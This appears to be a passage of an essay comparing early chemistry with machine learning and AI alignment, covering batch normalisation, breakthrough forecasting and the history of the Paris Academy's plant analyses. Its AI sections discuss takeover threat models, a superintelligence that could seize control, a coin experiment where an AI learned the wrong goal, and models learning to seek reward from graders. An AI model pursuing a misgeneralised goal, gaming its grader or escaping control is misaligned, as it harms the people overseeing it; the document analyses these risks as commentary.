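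Days later, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) explained that the word "alchemy" had not been meant as an insult. It called for controlled experiments of the kind physicists do, more than for additional mathematics, and said that "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort. In this version of the comparison, AI lacks tested explanations of its own techniques.

One of their examples was gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts each number in a network slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Engineers change a network's design until gradient descent can train it, and drop designs it cannot train. A better training algorithm may then do worse on the designs that remain. Someone who sees this could easily conclude that gradient descent has special powers, when people have selected networks to suit it.

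### Batch normalisation

Rahimi also talked about batch normalisation, which shows how such an explanation can go wrong. A deep network passes its data through many layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Engineers train it on small batches of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced the technique in *Batch Normalization* (2015), inserted an extra step between layers. For each unit in a layer, the step takes the values z that the unit produces over the batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

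ẑ = (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε).

Here σ² is the variance and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance are both 5, and the new values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies these by one learned number and adds another, so it can use a different scale if that helps.

The normalisation step made training much faster. Ioffe and Szegedy explained this by what they called internal covariate shift. Every round of training changes the early layers, which changes the inputs to the later layers, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Normalisation was supposed to keep those inputs stable.

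The explanation was plausible, and researchers widely accepted it on little direct evidence. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested it by reintroducing the shifts in the layers' inputs that normalisation was supposed to reduce. They trained three versions of an image-recognition network, and in one they added random noise after each normalisation step, changing the noise's mean and spread every time.

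| Network | Inputs to the layers | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fairly stable | Slowest and least accurate |
| With batch normalisation | Fairly stable | Much better |
| With batch normalisation, then noise | Less stable than in the standard network | Nearly as good as without the noise |

If steady inputs caused the improvement, the noisy network should have lost it. The noise was strong enough to matter, because the same amount stopped the standard network from training at all.

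The mean and variance of the inputs may be a poor measure of how far the target moves, so Santurkar and colleagues measured the movement more directly. They calculated how training would adjust a layer, updated the earlier layers, and calculated the adjustment again. The two adjustments often differed more in networks with batch normalisation than in networks without it. In one 25-layer network with batch normalisation, they were almost unrelated, yet it still learned far better than the same network without batch normalisation.

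Their own explanation was that normalisation smooths the landscape. If the error is the height of the ground, gradient descent is like walking downhill when you can feel only the slope underfoot. On smooth ground the slope stays a good guide for longer, so the walker can safely take bigger steps. Early in training, the slope along each step changed nearly a hundred times less with normalisation than without it.

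There is evidence against this explanation too. In a valley of height ½sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and s is the sharpness of the curve, the slope is sx, so a step of size η moves the walker from x to (1 − ηs)x. The walker settles at the bottom only if s is less than 2/η. If η is 0.1, the limit is 20, and in a valley of sharpness 25 every step multiplies x by −1.5. Cohen and colleagues found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that sharpness rises to this limit during training and then stays near it, with or without batch normalisation. They saw no evidence that batch normalisation makes the ground smoother along the path that training takes. But they used all the examples at every step, while engineers normally use small batches.

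With small batches, the overall sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In 2025, researchers posed the question of why this happens as an open problem, which *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) solves. The paper leaves open why batch normalisation helps.

In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced a related step, layer normalisation, with a simple S-shaped function, tanh(αx), in the kind of network that language models use. This function calculates no means or variances, yet accuracy on one image task rose from 82.3 to 82.5 per cent, and four language models with up to 70 billion adjustable numbers did about as well as before. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the important thing is to squash the extreme values, which make up roughly 1 per cent of the total. This may not apply to batch normalisation.

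There are other possible explanations for why normalisation helps. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that it limits a network's capacity. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that subtracting the mean also suppresses a steady negative drift in the network's weights, an effect nobody designed. The technique may well help for several reasons at once.

The textbooks *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still give the moving-target explanation, eight years after the noise experiment. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers the smoothing explanation because it is easier to test, but calls the two explanations complementary. Physicists took much longer than eight years to give up the caloric theory of heat after Rumford's cannon-boring experiments.

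Rahimi and Recht were right that a simple experiment could expose a bad explanation. But believing it had done engineers little harm, because they could see in every run whether the network was learning faster.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance.

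LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although in practice it often did. He compared this to looking under a street light for car keys you know you lost somewhere else.

The history of assaying, porcelain making and acid making supports LeCun's account. Rahimi accepted much of that account in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He agreed that "alchemical approaches are important", and said that the problem was mostly one of teaching. In his view, newcomers see whole models that work as if by magic, but need simple experiments and theorems to learn from.

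LeCun was answering a complaint about understanding, and his examples help much less with safety. Engineers learned to build boilers partly from boilers that burst. Cryptography is a less comforting precedent. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, whose author teaches cryptography, compares the field before the work of Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. People who used a cipher often could not tell that an enemy was reading their messages, so ciphers did not become safe through long use.

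### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI lacks any theory capable of making a superintelligence safe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the AI companies' safety plans to doomed efforts in alchemy and medicine. When alchemists in the year 1100 proposed half a dozen ways to turn lead into gold, none of them was going to work, and doctors who believed in the four humours had no chance of curing rabies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having several plans doesn't help if nobody in the field knows enough to make a good one.

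*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a web page that accompanies the book, describes a mature field, in which experts would have theories of what drives an AI's behaviour and how that changes as the AI becomes more capable. They would test these theories against each other and know which parts of the system to watch.

The same page describes the *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its owner, OceanGate, had fitted the hull with strain gauges and acoustic sensors. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the hull. OceanGate had no theory of what the measurements meant, and nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. After a few more deep dives, the *Titan* imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

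In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people probably could not recognise a correct solution to alignment if they saw one. They say that in seventy years scientists have made only a little progress in understanding intelligence.

The historians' defence of alchemists does little to weaken this version of the comparison, because Starkey and Homberg measured carefully and tested their ideas and still did not make gold. But an analogy can only illustrate a danger. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables and vague theoretical arguments instead of evidence. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, thinks the book describes well how little anyone understands these systems, but sees no way to disprove its forecast.

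### The first critical try

Soares had set out a more detailed argument in 2023, in his essay on AI as a science. It seems odd to say that AI "used to be a science" when nobody had a capable AI to study, and that it stopped being one when researchers could run tests like the noise experiment. His argument doesn't depend on the label, however. He thinks AI lacks a theory that people could trust in conditions where nobody has tested it. In outline, it runs:

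1. Researchers can safely test only AI systems that are too weak to overpower people.
2. If AI keeps improving, some system will eventually be strong enough.
3. That system will be in a situation that no test reproduced, because it could really take control.
4. Researchers therefore need a theory to tell them whether its good behaviour in tests will continue.
5. New theories often fail the first time someone relies on them in new conditions, and here people would get no second try.

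Soares illustrates the third step with a country that is thinking of making a man called Bob its dictator. The citizens could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behavior there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

For the fifth step he uses Newton's mechanics, which had passed a huge number of tests but would still misdirect a probe travelling close to the speed of light. There were only slight warnings, such as Mercury's orbit turning faster than the theory predicts, by 43 seconds of arc a century. *IABIED Book Review* (IABIED abbreviates the book's title) explains that the book also uses the example of space probes, which engineers usually cannot repair after launch.

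The review also describes an objection to such comparisons, which is that neural networks are much less fragile than rockets. Engineers can often swap two neighbouring layers of a language model with little harm, whereas swapping a rocket's fuel tank for a fin would wreck it. This is good evidence that networks tolerate damage, but it does not address Soares's main worry, that a system could work very well and have the wrong goal.

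Soares doubts that more science alone would be enough. Researchers who understood AI well enough to control it could also make it more powerful, and he expects the extra power to come first. The explosion at Essonnes is a small precedent from chemistry, since the oxygen theory had led chemists to a stronger explosive before anyone could predict how it would behave. Soares also doubts that officials could tell real solutions from false ones while the field has no agreed theory.

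### An army that must not stage a coup

*IABIED* (2025), a more critical review of the book, rejects the alchemy comparison because alchemists failed every time they tried to make gold, while tests of today's AI give moderately promising results. The reviewer thinks alignment is more like building an army that will not stage a coup. Training usually makes soldiers obey a civilian government, and the reasons they sometimes don't are understood. The hard part is checking that they will still obey in circumstances unlike their training.

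The reviewer is about 75 per cent confident that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely. In the reviewer's view, the largest obstacle is observing how corrigible a system is, meaning how readily it lets people correct it or shut it down.

*IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment that shows what such a check has to detect. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got it. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned exactly the same reward in training, so success there could not show which goal the AI had learned. The researchers exposed the difference by changing only the coin's position, in a setting where the AI's failure hurt nobody.

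The army is not a very reassuring comparison. Officers have attempted hundreds of coups since 1950. Governments also have advantages over their soldiers that they would not have over a superintelligence. Ministers understand soldiers' motives because both are human, and no general is far cleverer than everyone watching him.

The reviewer partly agrees, and thinks building a superintelligence without help from better AI would be unacceptably risky. But the reviewer expects people to have that help, and thinks the danger depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI took a decade to go from human level to clearly but not dramatically superhuman, people could improve their defences along the way, and AI would be unlikely to conquer them. If it took days, Yudkowsky and Soares would probably be right. The two sides therefore disagree more about how suddenly AI will become dangerous than about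 whether alignment resembles alchemy.

### Guzey's optimism

Alexey Guzey agreed that alignment research had been alchemy, but thought it was starting to change. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* rests mainly on a paper that Collin Burns and colleagues had published in 2022. For Guzey the central problem is how to evaluate an AI when people don't understand what it is doing. Burns and colleagues tried to find out what a language model treats as true without relying on its answers. They gave it statements and their opposites, and searched its internal values for a quantity p that behaved like a probability:

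p(statement) + p(opposite) ≈ 1, with one of the two close to 1.

The method did not require anyone to label which statements were true. But properties other than truth fit the same pattern. If a text is about a person with firm opinions, "this person would agree" also holds for exactly one of the two statements, and the formula cannot distinguish the person's opinion from the truth. Guzey thought the method probably would not solve alignment, but took it as proof that such work was possible.

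Guzey's history is weaker. He dates the change from alchemy to chemistry to about 1700, and credits better equipment and a shift from mystical goals to systematic study of materials. But Starkey was already studying materials systematically in the 1650s, and the main change in Paris in the 1720s was in what chemists could respectably say in public. Guzey also concludes that fields normally grow out of their speculative stage, but his examples, such as flight and neural networks, all succeeded. Astrology never became a science, even though astrologers calculated the positions of the planets for centuries.

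Guzey advised newcomers to stop reading the old literature and think for themselves. In 1773, by contrast, Lavoisier read what he could find about gases and planned to repeat the experiments. Guzey also acknowledged that he did not know whether alignment was turning into chemistry.

### Chymistry and machine learning compared

| | Chymistry before about 1720 | Machine learning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
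| Measurement | Chymists weighed solids and liquids but lost the gases | Researchers can read every number in a network they have, but seldom know which ones matter |
| Secrecy | Authors used cover names and left out steps | Many researchers publish papers and code; companies keep much about their best models secret |
| Replication | Readers first had to guess the ingredients | Anyone can rerun published code, but few can afford to train a large model |
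| Explanation | Wrong theory of metals, sound working knowledge of many reactions | Exact knowledge of each calculation, little knowledge of what they add up to |
| Prediction | Reliable for familiar reactions | Often good for overall performance, poor for new behaviour |
| Goal | Gold, which no chemical process can make | Alignment, which nobody has shown to be impossible |
| Cost of failure | A lost batch, an injury or some deaths | With a superintelligence, possibly everyone's life |

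Machine learning is much better at replication than early chemistry was. German chemists needed about three years to settle whether the red calx of mercury gives off oxygen. One of Rahimi and Recht's examples was a network whose training broke down after a small change in rounding, and a colleague found the cause within days. The change had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht published the correction. Another colleague doubted a second example because it used an extreme setting, so they repeated it with a milder one and posted the code publicly.

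Chymistry and machine learning lack different kinds of explanation. Chymists knew nothing reliable about the smallest parts of matter, but they had useful knowledge about acids, metals and salts, which Geoffroy could put in a table. Machine-learning researchers know exactly what happens at the lowest level, because a network is only arithmetic, but they have no comparable table of a few dozen well-understood components and the rules for how they combine. If Chalmers is right that theories of ultimate particles gave chymists little guidance, it is not surprising that knowing the arithmetic gives researchers so little guidance.

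Scaling laws let engineers forecast a model's average error from its size and training data, and interpretability researchers can trace some of the computations inside it. But neither method yet shows what a much more capable model would try to do. Researchers can test narrower ideas about what training encourages, including one about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

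More varied training, with the same amount of computing, may favour strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward for its own sake. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward up to 1,000 times. If it spreads those attempts evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can earn a reward at most ten times, but working out what the grader rewards can still earn one every time. Researchers could check this by training models on narrower and broader sets of tasks. Boyle's theory of particles never gave chymists such a definite test. The idea is still only a hypothesis about tendencies in training, and is far from a method for making a superintelligence safe.

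### Impossible goals and fatal failures

The comparison is weakest on the goal and the consequences of failure. Alchemists' plans to make gold in 1100 failed because no furnace or acid can change an atomic nucleus, and a modern chemist with the same equipment would fail too. Their field was immature, which explains why they kept trying but not why they failed. Other people with equally poor theories made porcelain and sulphuric acid, which a furnace can produce.

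Nobody has found a comparable barrier to alignment. Even Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle build an AI that cares about human values, but they believe today's training methods are the wrong tool, much as a furnace is the wrong tool for making gold. The coin experiment gives that belief some support, since training on rewards could not distinguish two goals. But it also suggests an ordinary remedy, varying the training, though nobody knows how well such remedies will work.

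Their other example, rabies, fits alignment better, because a treatment was possible. Louis Pasteur began treating people successfully in 1885 without having identified the microbe that causes the disease. Unlike the doctors who believed in the four humours, he had a partly correct theory, that microbes cause such diseases. He had also tried his vaccine first on dogs, where he could accept some deaths.

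Chymists could also recover from failures, but if a superintelligence took control, nobody could learn from the mistake. The history of chemistry offers no evidence on whether a superintelligence would take control, since no substance in a chymist's laboratory could plan against him. If Soares is right that there would be no second try after a failed first critical one, then the porcelain makers and even Pasteur are poor precedents, because they all succeeded after surviving failures.

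## Could the breakthroughs in chemistry have been scheduled?

In 1668 the Paris Academy set out to discover what plants are made of. It had state money, a laboratory and an apothecary willing to do little else, and the work went on for more than thirty years. This was the closest early chemistry came to trying to schedule a breakthrough, although the academicians never set a deadline.

### Thirty years of distilling plants

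The Academy was planning a natural history that would describe and illustrate every known plant. Duclos, its leading chymist, persuaded his colleagues to include chemical analyses. Stroup's *A Company of Scientists* (1990) identifies three aims that lasted to the end of the century: to learn what plants are made of, to improve medicine, and to understand why some plants feed people.

The apothecary Claude Bourdelin distilled from June 1668 until he died in October 1699. Foulcher (2018), in *Laboratoire de l'Académie royale de sciences*, puts the laboratory's total at nearly 2,000 analyses. A later fair copy, in alphabetical order starting with apricots, runs to 3,015 pages. The crown paid the academicians pensions and spent more than 25,000 livres on engravings for the book.

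From about 1670 Bourdelin worked as follows:

1. He put the plant in a glass or earthenware retort and attached a receiver. A thorough analysis used up about a hundred pounds of plant.
2. He started with a fire that barely warmed the retort, and raised the heat little by little for about two weeks.
3. He emptied the receiver each time he raised the heat, and often in between. One plant could give him as many as fourteen different products.
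4. He weighed the products and tested the liquids with substances that change colour in acids and alkalis. Chemists also identified many distillates by tasting them.
5. He treated the ashes to extract their salts.

Bourdelin worked carefully, but he got the same things from nearly every plant: watery liquids, acid and ammonia-like spirits, oils, salts and earth. Denis Dodart, the physician who took over the project from Duclos in the 1670s, hoped the proportions would explain the differences between plants. But when Bourdelin repeated a distillation, the results sometimes changed dramatically, so small differences between two plants meant little. By 1676 he had produced more figures than Dodart could make sense of.

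The fire was destroying what the academicians were looking for. Sugar, starch and wood fibre all consist of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in similar proportions. If strong heat did nothing except drive off water, the reactions would be

sugar: C₆H₁₂O₆ → 6 C + 6 H₂O

starch or wood fibre: C₆H₁₀O₅ → 6 C + 5 H₂O.

Sugar would leave 40 per cent of its weight as charcoal, and starch or wood 44 per cent. Real distillation also makes acids, tars and gases, but these also vary little from plant to plant. Dodart came close to seeing the problem when he correctly concluded that distillation was missing what makes fruit nourishing. Peaches and apples seemed to yield little except water, so he supposed that they held an oil that only the stomach could extract.

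According to Goodman, in *The Application of Chemical Criteria to Biological Classification in the Eighteenth Century*, Homberg wrote in 1702 that even plants and animals gave the same products and that chemists need not put them in separate classes. Louis Lemery later went through Bourdelin's records and found that mushrooms, purslane and fumitory gave as much "volatile salt" as animal matter did. The salt was mostly ammonium carbonate, which forms when heat breaks down protein.

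The academicians knew the main objection from the start. English writers had been arguing for decades that fire makes new substances instead of separating old ones. Duclos came to prefer solvents, which he thought would leave a plant's constituents unchanged, but he weakened his case by recommending the alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent. Dodart sensibly answered that a liquid that broke down everything would also make all plants look the same. Borelly, a colleague less drawn to alchemy, argued for solvents too, but he died in 1689. Stroup attributes much of the Academy's persistence with fire to Bourdelin. He had little power there, but he refused to use any other method, and nobody else would analyse plants full-time.

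The Academy could not even predict when its book would appear. Dodart published an introductory volume in 1676 and planned to add a part every year. Around 1681 thieves stole the second part from him as he travelled into Paris. He rewrote it, and that December the academicians had three volumes ready, but Colbert would not pay for more engravings. In 1685 the Academy's secretary expected a volume soon. A year later a spokesman for the minister Louvois dismissed the chemists' "curious" research as a game and told them to do something useful, and work on the book nearly stopped. In 1694 the botanist Joseph Pitton de Tournefort promised in print that the book would soon appear. Four years later he announced that it would never appear, at least in the form first planned.

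Thefts and ministers' decisions can explain the missing book, but not why the chemistry failed, since Bourdelin kept distilling throughout. *How practical methods and interpretations of composition evolved in eighteenth-century chemical analysis* describes how pharmacists stopped using fire and turned to solvents to extract a plant's constituents unaltered. Progress was still slow. Ferraz and Alfonso-Goldfarb (2015), in *Chemistry and the definition and isolation of 'active principles' of plants*, note that plant substances remained difficult even after Lavoisier's group had made it possible to analyse many minerals. Chemists isolated morphine, the main drug in opium, only in the early nineteenth century. The Academy would therefore have missed even a hundred-year deadline from Colbert for finding out what makes a plant act on the body.

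### Lavoisier's plan and the soda prize

Lavoisier did much better with his plan of 1773. He wanted to know what air does in combustion and calcination, and by 1785 he had an answer good enough for him to attack phlogiston openly. But he could not have predicted that date in advance, because he depended on other people's discoveries.

Some of that help was easier to anticipate than the rest. Blumenthal (2013) points out in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution* that Lavoisier had already published a hypothesis about the air that left room for a gas like oxygen. But the composition of water surprised him, and he completed a reasonably full theory only after he learned it. In 1773 he still believed water was an element, so he could hardly have scheduled the discovery that it is a compound.

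Unlike Bourdelin, he could also check his results by turning mercury into a calx, turning the calx back into mercury, and seeing whether the gas and the weights agreed. Bourdelin could not put a lettuce back together from its fourteen distillates, so he could not tell which of them had been in the lettuce. This difference seems more important than the difference in time or money. An official comparing the two projects at the start might well have noticed it, but he could not have used it to predict the date of a breakthrough.

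A practical target is easier to set. Soap and glass makers needed soda (sodium carbonate), and the Academy offered 2,400 livres for a way to make it from common salt. Duhamel's work on salt and soda in 1736 had given chemists good reason to think this was possible. Nicolas Leblanc, surgeon to the Duke of Orléans, patented a process in September 1791.

2 NaCl + H₂SO₄ → Na₂SO₄ + 2 HCl

Na₂SO₄ + CaCO₃ + 2 C → Na₂CO₃ + CaS + 2 CO₂

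Leblanc never received the prize. Histories date the offer to either 1775 or 1783, so the wait was either sixteen or eight years. Confidently predicting a date would have been risky even for a goal that chemists had good reason to think achievable.

The soda process was a practical improvement that required no new idea of what substances are. It is harder to offer a prize for an idea, because judges who don't already know the right answer may not recognise it, whereas any competent chemist can check whether a powder is soda. The Academy tried in 1738, when it asked for essays on the nature of fire. It divided the prize between the mathematician Leonhard Euler and two other authors, and also printed essays by Voltaire and Émilie du Châtelet. None of them proposed anything like the oxygen theory.

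### Three opinions about chemistry's future

As for the odds, a few eighteenth-century writers did say whether they expected chemistry to change.

The physician Gabriel-François Venel called for a revolution in chemistry in 1753, in his article on the subject for the French *Encyclopédie*. He wanted chemistry to stand at least level with mathematical physics. He thought only a skilled, enthusiastic and bold chemist with a favourable position and some luck could bring this about. In his view, the chemist should first win scholars' attention by making a noise and sounding sure of himself, and give his reasons afterwards.

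This is a fairly good description of Lavoisier, who was ten at the time. But Venel described what a revolution would require and did not say one was likely. He was also mainly concerned with chemistry's reputation. Eigler (2024), in *History-Writing as a Scientific Intervention*, places him among several French authors who used the history of chemistry to defend its standing among the sciences.

In 1773 the pharmacist Antoine Baumé, who believed in phlogiston, reported that some natural philosophers thought fixed air would replace it and cause "a total revolution" in chemistry. They were right that chemists would abandon phlogiston, but wrong about which gas would replace it. They had some evidence, since a leading French journal published many papers on gases that year. They may also have been repeating what they had heard of Lavoisier's plans, in which case their prediction reflected the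 hopes of the man who was trying to start the revolution.

The philosopher Immanuel Kant was much less hopeful. He wrote in 1786 that chemistry was a systematic art and not a proper science, because its principles came only from experience and nobody could derive them mathematically. He doubted that anyone would ever find the necessary laws for the forces between particles. Lavoisier had completed most of his theory by then, but it didn't disprove Kant's prediction, because it contained no such laws. Although the theory would have failed his test for a proper science, Kant wrote in 1797 that there was only one chemistry, Lavoisier's.

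Venel, Baumé's philosophers and Kant gave no numbers or dates, and each had a different event in mind, so nobody can work out how good their judgement was. Historians also remember Venel and Baumé because a revolution did follow. Testing whether such predictions are reliable would require collecting the failed ones too.

### When did chemists discover oxygen?

A forecaster also has to say what would count as success. Kuhn argued in 1962 that even the discovery of oxygen has no exact date. Scheele isolated the gas in 1771 or 1772 but did not publish until 1777, and Bayen obtained it in April 1774, a few months before Priestley. Priestley and Lavoisier both mistook it at first for a gas they already knew.

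Kuhn said that discovering a new kind of thing takes time, because people have to recognise both that it exists and what it is. By a strict standard, Lavoisier did not discover oxygen, since he believed to the end of his life that it caused acidity and that the gas contained caloric. Kuhn was willing to say that chemists discovered oxygen between 1774 and about 1777, but he thought any more precise date would be arbitrary.

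Most forecasters could tolerate three years of uncertainty about when a gas was discovered. The date of the new theory is much less certain. Suppose someone in 1760 had bet that there would be a new theory of combustion by 1780. Lavoisier read a paper in 1777 that explained combustion without phlogiston, which would have won the bet unless its terms required other chemists to accept the theory. His colleague Fourcroy later wrote that Lavoisier "was truly alone in his opinion" from 1777 to 1785.

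Blumenthal argues that in chemistry the crisis came after the new theory, whereas Kuhn believed that a crisis always came first. Almost all the people who discovered the new gases believed they were doing normal phlogiston chemistry. French chemists began to talk and act as if their theory was in trouble only after Lavoisier had a full replacement and attacked them with it in 1785. A forecaster waiting for signs of crisis would have noticed the revolution several years late.

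### One success in 120 years

We can also estimate the odds from the past record. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of at least one within T years is again P(T) = 1 − exp(−rT), but r is hard to find.

If we count the oxygen theory as chemistry's only conceptual breakthrough in the 120 years from 1666, when Colbert founded the Academy, to 1785, the obvious estimate of r is 1/120 per year. That gives an 8 per cent chance of a breakthrough in any decade.

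But a single event is compatible with very different rates. Statisticians find the limits of a 95 per cent range by asking which rates would make the record surprising:

- If r were very low, even one breakthrough would be a surprise. The lower limit is the rate at which only 2.5 per cent of such periods would contain any. Solving 1 − exp(−120r) = 0.025 gives r = 0.00021.
- If r were very high, there should have been more than one. The upper limit is the rate at which only 2.5 per cent of such periods would contain one or none. Solving exp(−120r) × (1 + 120r) = 0.025 gives r = 0.046.

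| | r per year | Average wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.00021 | about 4,700 years | 0.2% | 1% |
| Central value | 0.0083 | 120 years | 8% | 34% |
| Upper limit | 0.046 | about 22 years | 37% | 90% |

A minister could sensibly ignore a 0.2 per cent chance but not a 37 per cent one, and he cannot work out from the history of chemistry which of these chances he faces.

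The estimate also depends on the starting year. If the count begins in 1727, when Hales published his work on the air in solids, the central value doubles to 16 per cent per decade. If it begins with Black's paper of 1756, the value is 28 per cent. There is a case for the later dates, because a chemist who could collect gases and tell them apart was surely more likely to explain combustion than one who couldn't. But that means r was not constant, and a single success isn't enough to measure how it changed.

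A more serious problem is that the success determined when the period ends. A forecaster in 1770 would have seen 105 years without a breakthrough, so the simplest estimate of r would have been zero. By 1785, it would have been 1 in 120.

Choosing chemistry as the example introduces the same bias on a larger scale. If a hundred fields each had a true rate of 0.002 breakthroughs per year, about 21 of them would have had a breakthrough after 120 years. A historian who wrote only about those 21 would find at least one breakthrough in every 120-year record and estimate a rate of at least 0.0083 per year, more than four times the true rate. Historians seldom write books about fields like the other 79. Alice Stroup's book about the Academy's failed plant research is a useful correction, but one failure and one success are still a very small sample.

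### Could more effort have helped?

The sociologist Robert Merton provided the best-known evidence on whether effort makes discoveries happen sooner. In 1961 he discussed 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. He thought this was the normal pattern, and that once a field has the necessary knowledge and enough people are working on a problem, somebody will solve it and no individual is indispensable.

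If Priestley had never bought his burning lens, chemists would have learned of oxygen gas from Scheele's book in 1777, or perhaps sooner from someone following up Bayen's work. The more people heated calces and tested gases, the sooner one of them was likely to find it.

The oxygen theory fits less well, because nobody else was close to completing it. The historian Carleton Perrin counted Bayen and a few others as early converts, but Blumenthal doubts this. Bayen never worked with Lavoisier's group, and he arranged the republication of a book by the physician Jean Rey that undermined Lavoisier's claim to originality. Rey had argued in 1630 that tin and lead gain weight from the air. He and Lavoisier had that idea independently, but 140 years apart, and Rey had almost no influence on chemistry. Other chemists would very probably have found the gas without Lavoisier, but it is much less clear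 how long they would have taken to find the theory.

In 1963, the historian Derek de Solla Price gave a simple argument against treating Merton's numbers as evidence that discoveries are inevitable. In his example, a thousand blindfolded people each grab an apple at random from a tree with a thousand apples. On average, one person grabs each apple, and the chance that exactly k people grab a given apple is e⁻¹/k!.

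| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Apples grabbed by that many hands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |

Price chose a thousand apples to match the size of Merton's list, but the shape of the two columns is also remarkably similar. Chance alone could therefore produce many simultaneous discoveries. In the same model, nobody touches 368 of the apples, so over a third of the possible discoveries go unmade and no particular discovery is inevitable. More effort reduces that number, though, and with two thousand people only 135 apples are left.

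The model assumes, however, that every apple is within reach. Bourdelin's was not, since no amount of distilling could have shown him the sugar in a peach. A better model for his case includes the probability q that a method can work at all:

P(T) = q × (1 − exp(−rT)).

Suppose the Academy had given distillation a 20 per cent chance of being a suitable method, and that a suitable method would succeed at a rate of 0.05 per year. The chance of success within ten years would then be 8 per cent. Doubling the effort would raise it to 13 per cent, but even unlimited effort could not raise it above 20 per cent. Spending the extra money on a second, independent method with the same prospects would instead raise the ten-year chance to 15 per cent and the maximum to 36 per cent.

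These figures are invented, but the academicians did have a choice of this kind. They had been discussing solvents since 1668 and had serious doubts about fire within eight years. A second full-time chemist willing to try solvents would probably have helped them more than another thousand distillations. He might still not have succeeded in the seventeenth century, given how long the pharmacists took.

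### Butterfield's "postponed" revolution

The historian Herbert Butterfield thought that chemistry's breakthrough had come late, and he called a chapter of his 1949 book "The Postponed Scientific Revolution in Chemistry". By the end of the seventeenth century, physicists had transformed mechanics, and chemists were already doing plenty of experiments. Butterfield concluded that experiments and better techniques cannot make a modern science without the right framework of ideas, and he blamed the phlogiston theory for leading chemists away from one. If he was right, better thinking might have saved chemists most of a century.

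Some evidence supports him. Besides Rey, the English physician John Mayow argued in 1674 that burning and breathing both use up one part of the air. He put candles and small animals under glass vessels standing in water and saw the water rise. Both men wrote before Stahl developed the phlogiston theory.

Butterfield called the revolution in chemistry postponed because it came later than the one in physics. He gave no good reason why chemists, who had to purify their materials before studying them, should have kept pace with astronomers, who could observe the planets directly. He also treated the years between Boyle and Lavoisier as a delay, although in those years chemists drew up the affinity tables and worked out much of the chemistry of salts and metals that Lavoisier later used.

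Guerlac offers a more specific explanation of the timing. Chemists had long weighed solids and liquids, and Lavoisier's advance was to weigh gases as well. To do this he combined two largely separate traditions, Continental mineral and pharmaceutical chemistry and British work on gases. The British work had produced little of use before Hales, and its most important early result, Black's, dates from 1756.

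On this view, the avoidable delay was closer to fifteen years than a hundred, and some of it arose because French readers had seen only a short extract from Black's paper. No one can know what a French chemist would have done with the whole text, but translating it would have taken far less work than thirty years of distilling plants.

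## Can breakthroughs in machine learning and alignment be scheduled?

Historians of chemistry have one famous success to study, while machine-learning researchers can compare hundreds of models on shared tests and often know roughly how much computing went into each. These records cover only a few years, but they show AI improving at a fairly steady pace, though hardly anyone predicted the specific ideas behind the improvement.

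### A steady total of unpredictable ideas

Tests of AI wear out quickly. A test that separated good models from bad ones in 2021 may give every model of 2025 nearly full marks, so a long record has to combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. For a model of capability C and a test of difficulty D, they assumed that

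score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and α sets its steepness. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Fitting all the scores at once puts every model on one scale, including models that never took the same test.

They then separated better algorithms from bigger computers. If training a model takes F arithmetic operations, then

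C = k log F + b,

where b rises when engineers get more capability out of the same computing. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by the company Meta, because within each family the size changes and the training recipe doesn't. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

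exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations this year will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year.

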